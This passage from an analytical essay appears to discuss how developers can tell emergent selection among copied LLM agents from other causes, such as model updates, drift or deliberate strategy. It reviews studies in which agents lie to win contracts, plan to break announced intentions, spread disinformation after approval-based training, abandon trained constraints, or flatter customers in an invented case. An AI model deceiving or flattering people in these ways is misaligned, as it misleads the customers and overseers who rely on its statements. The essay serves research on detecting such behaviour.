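where vᵢ is the variant's share of the population at time tᵢ. An ordinary t-test then checks whether the average Y differs from zero. The test does not require the population size, because that affects only how widely the Y values scatter, and the t-test estimates the scatter from the data.

In the travel company's four-week record from the last section, the share of agents that skip confirmation rose from 25% to 35%, 47%, 55% and 70%. The rescaled changes are 0.163, 0.179, 0.113 and 0.213. Their average is 0.167, which gives a t-value of 8.0 and a p-value of 0.004. The frequency increment test therefore rejects drift, but it does not show selection, because it assumes there is no mutation bias, which could also make the changes average more than zero. The lockstep run accounts for this bias.

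The test also cannot identify which part of a prompt was selected. Feder and colleagues designed it for a gene that varies independently of all others, and note that a positive result may come from selection on another gene always inherited with the one being tested. An agent usually inherits a whole prompt, so a useless line can spread because the same prompt contains a useful one.

The test's assumptions also fit a population of twenty agents poorly. In simulations of 10,000 individuals, the test worked well only when the population size times the advantage exceeded about 10. If the same rule holds for twenty agents, the advantage must be above about 50%. But a variant with that advantage goes from half the population to 95% in about six generations, and observations after a takeover are useless. When checking for false alarms, Feder and colleagues kept takeovers rare by limiting the number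 of generations in each simulated record to a tenth of the population size. For twenty agents, that limit would be two generations.

Repeating a competition can make up for having few time points. Feder and colleagues also analysed yeast populations that had evolved for 500 generations and then competed against a reference strain. Each competition had only two time points, so the researchers combined the changes in frequency from at least three repeats. At the 5% level, the test detected selection in all the populations in the two larger size groups but in only about 34% of those in the smallest group. An experimenter could likewise run several independent competitions between evolved agents and stored founders, and combine one change in frequency from each.

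### How the choice of interval affects the result

The test result can depend on how often counts are taken. If the travel company had counted only at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, the p-value would have been 0.033 instead of 0.004, even though the agents' behavior would have been the same.

*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in English verbs. An earlier study had applied the test to 36 verbs with competing past tenses, such as "snuck" and "sneaked", and found signs of selection in six. Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis several times, dividing the same 200 years of text into periods of a different length each time. Most divisions showed signs of selection in three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake"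 showed signs of selection under most divisions.

The overall finding that most verbs showed no clear sign of selection therefore held, but many results for individual verbs did not. An experimenter studying a single variant relies on one such result, and so should fix the interval before the run begins. Choosing which part of a record to analyse is just as risky. Feder and colleagues got their best results for three yeast mutations from parts of the record that *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model* criticises as arbitrarily selected.

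A changing population size can also make the test inaccurate. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) corrects for this by using independent genes to estimate how strong drift was at each time. Prompts copied whole have no independent parts, so this correction won't work for them. Estimating the population size from changes in the variant's own frequency does not solve the problem either. Selection adds to those changes and makes the population look smaller than it is, as simulations in *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis* (Nené, Mustonen and Illingworth, 2016) showed. More simply, experimenters who work with agents can simulate drift directly, because they know the population size and every replacement.

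### Evolutionary activity

Measures of evolutionary activity cover a whole population instead of one variant. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) introduced them as a way to tell whether a system is evolving. In the simplest version, each type's score grows at every step according to how common the type is, so a dominant type that never changes keeps adding to the total.

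*Flow-Lenia* (2025) also uses a non-neutral version of the measure, which squares each increase in a type's share of the population and sums the squares over all types and time steps. It ignores decreases in share.

Squaring makes the total depend on the interval between observations. Suppose a type grows from 10% to 50% of the population over four rounds, by 10 percentage points each round. Measuring every round adds 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 to the total, while measuring only at the start and end adds 0.4² = 0.16. Measuring less often can also lower the total. A type that alternates between 50% and 60% adds 0.01 every second round if measured every round, but nothing if measured every second round.

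Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, using a simulated world where matter flows across a grid and carries the rules for its own movement. They compared several methods for deciding which rules a cell adopts when different streams meet. Activity rose as they lengthened the interval from 250 steps to 5,000, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Comparisons between conditions can therefore be sound if they all use the same interval, but a single activity value means little by itself. Totals also grew with world size and run length, so those need to match too.

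The measure does not reliably filter out neutral drift in small populations, although Michel and colleagues describe it as doing so. It ignores types whose shares stay constant, but drift makes shares move. Suppose two useless types alternate between 45% and 55% for twenty rounds. One of them rises by 10 points each round, so together they add 0.2 to the measure. A useful type that climbs steadily from 10% to 90% in eight rounds adds only 0.08. The measure therefore needs a neutral run or shadow population for comparison.

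The activity measure also needs a sensible definition of a type. If every differently worded prompt counts as its own type, no type grows beyond one agent, and each new agent in a population of twenty adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total. The token market and the neutral run replaced almost the same number of agents, so they would have nearly identical activity, even though accuracy collapsed in one and rose in the other. Misra (2009) warns in *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* that arbitrary definitions can also create false signs of evolution. Sorting prompts by what they tell an agent to do would be better, provided the experimenter fixes the categories in advance.

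### Selection within and between groups

A trait can help an agent within its group but harm the group. Suppose the travel company has two branches with ten agents each. Some agents take the easy bookings, which makes them look good compared with their colleagues but loses the branch customers. The company gives more places to the branch that does better.

| | Grabbers before | Grabbers after |
|---|---|---|
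| Branch A | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Branch B | 2 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| Both | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Grabbers rose from 80% to 87.5% of one branch and from 20% to 25% of the other, but their overall share stayed at 50%. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) gives a version of the Price equation with separate terms for selection within and between groups. Here, selection within branches contributes +6 percentage points and selection between them −6, so an experimenter who looked only at the overall share would miss both effects.

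This calculation requires known groups. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for detecting the same conflict in a family tree. A mutation that helps its carriers at first but harms them later should appear in the tree more often than a neutral mutation, but the branches it starts should be smaller and die out sooner.

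The researchers simulated an epidemic in which some virus mutations multiplied faster inside a patient but spread less well between patients. Because they had set these effects themselves, they could check whether the method detected them. With 200,000 simulated people, the test for smaller and shorter-lived branches detected twofold effects in all five runs, but effects of 10% or 30% in only two of ten. With 1.2 million people, it detected the 30% effects in all five runs and the 10% effects in none.

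The method gave many false alarms when Moreno and colleagues compared each branch with branches of all ages. A branch that begins late has less time to grow and may face different conditions. Comparing only branches that began in the same month greatly reduced the false alarms. Simulated vaccination and public health measures weakened the test again. Even with 1.2 million people, it then found only one of ten cases with effects of 10% or 30%.

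An experiment with twenty agents can't produce trees of that size. Moreno and colleagues consider their statistics unreliable when a mutation has appeared fewer than about 30 times. If a rewriting model deletes the confirmation line from one copy in ten, reaching that minimum takes about 300 copies. That is six runs as long as those in the token market. The experimenter would also have to decide which rewordings count as the same mutation, and traits that agents pick up from shared notes would confound the test.

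Moreno and colleagues suggest raising the mutation rate to get more cases. With prompts, that would also make copies less like their parents and strengthen mutation bias. They also regard the evidence from a tree as circumstantial and recommend using it to choose mutations for direct tests, an approach that suits agents better. An experimenter can restore only the deleted line in a stored agent and let the two versions compete, first within one group and then in separate groups.

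## How a developer could tell selection from other causes

Competitions between stored agents need a laboratory. A developer whose agents already serve customers usually notices only that their behaviour has changed, and selection is one of many possible causes. The remedy depends on the cause, even if Müller and colleagues are right that deception gives AI systems leverage over people "whether evolved or emerging from training". If the agents learned to deceive because the reward was badly chosen, the developer has to change the reward. If customers keep renewing deceptive agents and dropping honest ones, retraining will help only until the next deceptive variant appears.

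Biologists face the same problem when animals and plants change as the climate warms. Merilä and Hendry (2014), in *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity*, ask whether a change is inherited or only each individual's response to its conditions, whether selection or drift caused any inherited change, and which feature of the environment was responsible. Red-billed gulls, for example, became smaller, but the evidence suggested that this was due to stress on individual birds rather than adaptation.

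Researchers often skip these questions. *Evolutionary and plastic responses to climate change in terrestrial plant populations* surveyed 38 studies, 35 of which attributed the response they observed to climate change. Twelve of those 35 relied on common sense alone. Merilä and Hendry also object to the opposite habit of assuming that a change is not inherited until someone proves otherwise. A developer who attributes every change to "the model" makes the same mistake.

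### Eight rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts that emergent selection does not | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from pretraining | The first agents already have the trait at full strength | Test stored founders |
| Learning in a conversation or memory file | An agent acquires the trait during its life and loses it when someone clears its notes | Test the same agent with and without its notes |
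| Model update | Unrelated lineages change on the same day | Run the same prompts on the old and new models |
| Training on a reward | The trait changes with the weights, even if nobody copies or removes an agent | Run the same prompts on weights from before and after training |
| People choosing versions they like | The trait stops spreading when the people choosing can't see it | Hide the trait from them and record their reasons |
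| Mutation bias | Copies differ from their parents in the same direction, whichever parents a lottery picks | Compare parents with copies, or use a neutral run |
| Drift | The trait rises in some repeat populations and falls in others | Repeat the run, or shuffle the copying records |
| Deliberate strategy | Agents change their behaviour when they learn that the rules have changed | Change what agents know about the rules |

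Several of these causes can operate at once, and pretraining often supplies the variants that selection acts on. In the art auctions in *Do Language Models Deceive?*, models used deceptive tactics in 44% of competitive interactions without being instructed to. A developer who first measured deception six months after launch and found a similar rate could easily conclude that the deception had evolved, even if the models had been just as deceptive at launch.

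Habits from pretraining can also look like adaptation, because a model behaves differently in different surroundings. The prompts in Pasichnyk's survival games contained no advice on strategy. In the harshest game, which lasted five turns, agents used up 15 units of food per turn. Moves made up 67.7% of their actions, and they made no trades. Searching for food is a sensible response to hunger, but no agent had inherited it from a survivor of an earlier game, because each game started afresh.

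Learning from experience can change agents for much longer than a single game. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that gradually abandon the constraints they learned in training as they interact with the world after deployment. This can happen to a single agent that nobody copies, so it doesn't require selection.

What agents write before they act can be evidence of deliberate strategy. In *When Agents Lie*, three leading models played six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, announced its intention to the others and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. That rules out simple confusion but not selection, because a population could evolve a stronger tendency to make such plans. To separate deliberate strategy from selection, the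 experimenter has to keep agents from knowing what gets them copied, as in the simulated market.

Selection occurs when people choose the agent versions they like, but the records of which agents copied which look the same whether a manager wanted polite agents or wanted agents that were cheap to run and happened to be polite. To tell designed selection from emergent selection, the developer also has to know what the manager saw and why she chose those agents.

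### The most telling observation

Emergent selection is the best explanation when a trait spreads because agents with it stay longer or leave more copies, even though the trait doesn't help the developer's goal or even harms it. The trait should also stop spreading when the agents to keep and copy are chosen at random. The collapse of accuracy in the token market fits this description.

A trait that doesn't serve the goal is better evidence of selection than one that does, because designers, training and strategic agents usually produce traits that serve some purpose. If the travel company's booking agents became better at finding cheap flights, any of these causes could be responsible. They are less likely to explain why the agents stopped confirming dates. Selection can also spread useful traits, but that is harder for a developer to show.

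A useless trait is not enough to show selection, since mutation bias and drift produce many of them. The developer also needs to see that agents with the trait left more copies than other agents. A model update that affected every agent equally would not cause that difference. But the difference could still be a coincidence if, for example, the agents that skip confirmation all work for the busiest branch, which needs more copies of everything. A lottery removes the link between an agent's branch and how often it is copied.

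After the lottery starts, the trait should stop spreading but not disappear, because the agents that have it keep the same prompts. Agents that adopted it deliberately to win copies would have a reason to drop it as soon as they heard about the lottery. The company should therefore start the lottery without telling the agents, watch for a few weeks, and then tell them. If the trait becomes less common after the announcement, at least some agents had adopted it to win copies.

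If the rewriting model also favours the trait, the spread will slow instead of stopping, and the size of the slowdown shows how much selection contributed.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Agents can become more deceptive under competition without any of this happening. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, and neither bidder can honestly promise that. The first is within budget but needs 21 days, while the second can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

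GPT-4o plays the client and receives only what the bidders write. A separate GPT-4o auditor compares each statement with the bidder's true abilities and counts the false claims. In a sample of 50 sessions, the client model and human experts picked the same winner 96% of the time.

After a session, each evolving agent learns whether it won, reflects on why, and rewrites its own strategy. It does this only once. The table shows the range across the six tested models when the instructions did not mention deception.

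| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one lie | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing a lie | 36–64% | 48–78% |

No agent left the population or was copied, so the rise in deception is due to learning from feedback. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in game theory means a strategy that, once common, keeps rare alternatives from spreading, but one rewrite by one agent can't show that deception meets this definition. A test would put a few honest agents into a deceptive population and follow both types for many generations.

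Most of the deception was also present before the agents had learned anything. Even the most honest model lied in 84% of sessions at that point, so pretraining and scenario design explain much more of the lying than the rewrite does. The agents' reflections suggest that the lies were deliberate. In a smaller test where the instructions allowed deception, Gemini's reflections showed an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's in 60%.

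The rewrite might also favour bolder claims, whatever the result of the session. The experiment compares agents that reflected freely with agents that were advised to be honest or to deceive, but it has no condition in which agents were told at random that they had won or lost. If those agents became just as deceptive, feedback on their actual results would not be the cause.

If the researchers used longer sessions after the rewrite, some of the jump in contracts won may come from the change of format. The figures from before the rewrite match the results of contests in which each bidder made a single statement. The two bidders together won at most 12% of these contests, although the client had instructions to name a winner. In longer debates, their win rates add up to 100%. Qwen's figures for lying are also hard to reconcile. They show a lie in 52% of turns and 88% of sessions, but these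 shares should be equal when each bidder makes only one statement.

The title's claim that "deception wins" rests partly on a comparison with agents advised to be honest. These agents also did well, and Gemini won every contract in the smaller test. When the researchers moved strategies from one scenario to nine new ones, Qwen won all nine after advice to deceive and 67% after advice to be honest. But the "honest" agents still lied in about 40% of their turns, and two of the models made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after free reflection. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of false claims. Both groups lied, so Boudry still doesn't have the contest between honest and deceptive agents that he asked for.

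An experimenter could run such a contest in the same arena. The bidders would start with prompts that differ in honesty and compete as in the simulated market, with contracts as their only income. The scenarios would need to include contracts that an honest agent can win. If false claims then became more common than in neutral runs, selection would have favoured deception.

### Models trained for an audience's approval

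In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) produced similar side effects by changing the weights of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

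They tested the trained models on new items against the untrained versions and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
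| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they compete more successfully. Qwen's posts support this, since disinformation nearly tripled as the model became more popular. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

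Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The shift towards more persuasive wording is therefore not just an artifact of the simulated audience.

The training method resembles selection in that messages compete and the winners influence later messages. But the researchers stated the aim, and each condition had only one model, so no lineage of agents could spread at another's expense. By the definitions used here, this is designed optimization with a side effect. Nobody scored disinformation, just as nobody scored accuracy in the token market. An unwanted trait that nobody rewarded is weak evidence of selection among agents, since ordinary training can also produce one.

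A developer can tell whether a trait came from the new weights or from the prompts by running the same prompts on the old weights. If the trait disappears, it came with the new weights. If it remains, it is in the prompts, and the developer has to find out how it got there.

El and Zou's comparison with the untrained model also does not rule out an effect of training in general, because any training on a model's own messages may change its style. Training another copy on versions picked by coin toss would show how much of the extra disinformation came from the audience's preferences. This copy would be a control for training, as a neutral run is for copying.

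### Records from live systems

Few companies will use a lottery across their whole service to answer a question about causes, but they can still learn a good deal from lineage records. Biologists use family trees to separate inherited change from responses to conditions. Merilä and Hendry point out that these trees are usually available only for a few vertebrate populations in which researchers have followed marked individuals for years. A software company can record every agent's parent automatically.

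A useful record of an agent includes its exact prompt and files, its parent, the model version, the dates when it started and stopped, and who copied or retired it and why. Companies should keep the files of retired agents, because without them nobody can check whether the retired agents differed from those that remained.

Live behaviour is a poor measure of an inherited trait because agents serve different customers. Biologists avoid this problem with common-garden studies, raising organisms from different populations under the same conditions. Researchers found an inherited shift in the timing of pitcher-plant mosquitoes' life cycle by repeating an old study years later, for which they had to recreate the original laboratory conditions accurately. A company can run old and new prompts on the same stored questions if it still has access to the same model.

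The company can then compare each prompt's trait with the number of copies it left, which gives the selection term of the Price equation. It should treat the periods before and after a model update as separate records, because an update could change both the trait and the reasons for copying. It should also compare agents within the same branch or under the same manager where it can. Otherwise, a busy manager who likes short prompts could make shortness look like an advantage everywhere.

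Records of this kind show only a correlation. To test the cause, a company can set aside a small share of its agents as a reserve and choose at random which of them to retire and which to copy. The reserve is in effect a neutral run inside the live service. Its new agents must descend from other reserve agents. If their parents came from the whole fleet, the new agents would inherit the results of all earlier selection, and the reserve would reveal only the effect of the latest round.

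The developer should assign customers at random to the reserve or the main fleet, and apply any safety check equally to both. The reserve will keep in service some poor agents that managers would have retired. That is acceptable when the agents answer questions about invoices, but it may not be when they give medical advice.

### Rana and Singh's checklist

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a deployed system contains "a functional evolutionary loop". Their assessment covers five properties:

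- The system can replicate or create new instances of agents on its own.
- Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and can be inherited.
- Something makes them vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging models or creating tools.
- Selection pressures arise from rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion.
- Agents can act on their surroundings through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an organisation's procedures.

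They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records. These would include merged models, reward models and deployment settings as well as prompts and memories, which is more than most companies would think to record. Before release, a system would have to stay within the copying limits and pass the shutdown tests described earlier, run in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and have an independent log of its riskier tool calls.

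The lineage records would be very useful, but the thresholds are not measurements. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios needs "measurable thresholds", yet they propose prohibitions and requirements that a system either meets or doesn't. Suppose cheap agents leave 1% more copies than expensive ones at one travel company and twice as many at another. Both companies would get the same answer on selection pressure, although the second population would change much faster.

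The checklist also omits how often agents are replaced, how strongly the rewriting model pushes a trait in one direction, and how much a population would change by chance. A developer could complete it correctly and still not know why the agents had changed. It is also unclear whether copying by staff counts as the first property. The travel company's employees make every copy, and selection still removed the confirmation step.

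A regulator could ask for three numbers that lineage records could supply: the share of agents replaced each month, the average difference between parents and their copies, and the number of copies left by agents with and without a trait of concern. Setting limits on these numbers would be harder, because nobody yet knows what levels are dangerous.

### An invented case: support agents that flatter

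In this invented case, a software company runs 100 support agents, one for each client. Every quarter, its account managers retire 20 agents and clone 20 of the remaining ones, using a language model to adapt each clone's prompt to a new client. The company wants its agents to solve customers' problems.

In April, 30 of the agents flatter customers, meaning they praise the customer in at least half of their replies. By July, 56 do. Flattering agents solve 70% of the problems they receive and the others solve 74%, so the change is not helping the agents solve problems.

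The company has stored all its prompts and can still use the April version of the model. It runs the April and July agents on the same set of old customer questions.

| Prompts | Model | Memory files | Agents that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | April | Empty | 30 |
| April | July | Empty | 40 |
| July | April | Empty | 42 |
| July | July | Empty | 52 |
| July | July | July notes | 56 |

The model update adds 10 flattering agents whichever set of prompts the company uses. The agents' saved notes add 4, and changes in the prompts add the remaining 12. The rise can be divided this way only because each cause adds the same number regardless of the others. If the update had added more flattering agents with the July prompts than with the April ones, part of the rise would have come from the combination of the new model and the new prompts.

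The lineage records divide the 12 further. They also contain each agent's average customer rating, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| April agents | Number | Retired | Cloned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, rated 4.5 or higher | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Flattering, rated lower | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain, rated 4.5 or higher | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Plain, rated lower | 54 | 18 | 0 |

If every clone had been exact, the 28 surviving flatterers and their 12 clones would have totaled 40, a rise of 10 due to selection. The rewriting model also turned 2 of the 8 clones of plain agents into flatterers, bringing the total to 42. On average, a flattering agent contributed 1.33 agents to the July population, counting itself if it survived, and a plain one contributed 0.86.

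Luck is unlikely to explain the 10. If the company had picked the agents to retire and clone by lottery, the number of flatterers would have stayed at 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. But this calculation assumes that each choice was independent. If one manager had made most of them, the evidence would be much weaker, so the company should look at each manager separately.

The managers selected for ratings by design. They cloned half of the highly rated agents and retired a third of the others, whether or not the agents flattered. If the managers had been responding to the flattery itself, they would have cloned a larger share of flatterers than of plain agents with the same rating. Flattery spread because 80% of flattering agents had high ratings, compared with about 23% of plain ones.

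That still doesn't prove that flattery earns high ratings, because flattering agents may have had easier customers. The company can test this by copying some stored prompts, removing only the lines that encourage praise, and randomly assigning customers to the original or edited versions. If the original versions get better ratings, flattery is the cause.

Deliberate strategy is unlikely if the agents never learned about the ratings. The company can test whether the model would use such a strategy by mentioning ratings in the prompts of a few test agents. If those agents flatter more, the model is capable of it, and the company needs to check that no other agent has learned about ratings from a customer or a shared note.

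A developer can't tell from the records why the July model flatters more than the April one. The provider may have trained the July model on users' approval, as El and Zou did with theirs, but only the provider could check by comparing versions from different stages of training.

A lottery reserve would not have helped much in a company this small. A 10% reserve would have held ten agents. Rewriting alone would raise the share of flatterers there to 33.5%, compared with 42% in the main fleet, a difference of less than one agent in a group of ten. With 2,000 agents and the same percentages, a reserve of 200 would contain about 67 flatterers instead of 84. Chance would typically move that number by about 4, so the company could see the difference within one quarter.

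The company can now choose a remedy for each cause. Ranking agents by problems solved instead of ratings should turn selection against flattery, since plain agents solve slightly more problems. It would not undo the effect of the model update. For that, the company would need to give the agents new instructions or use a different model.
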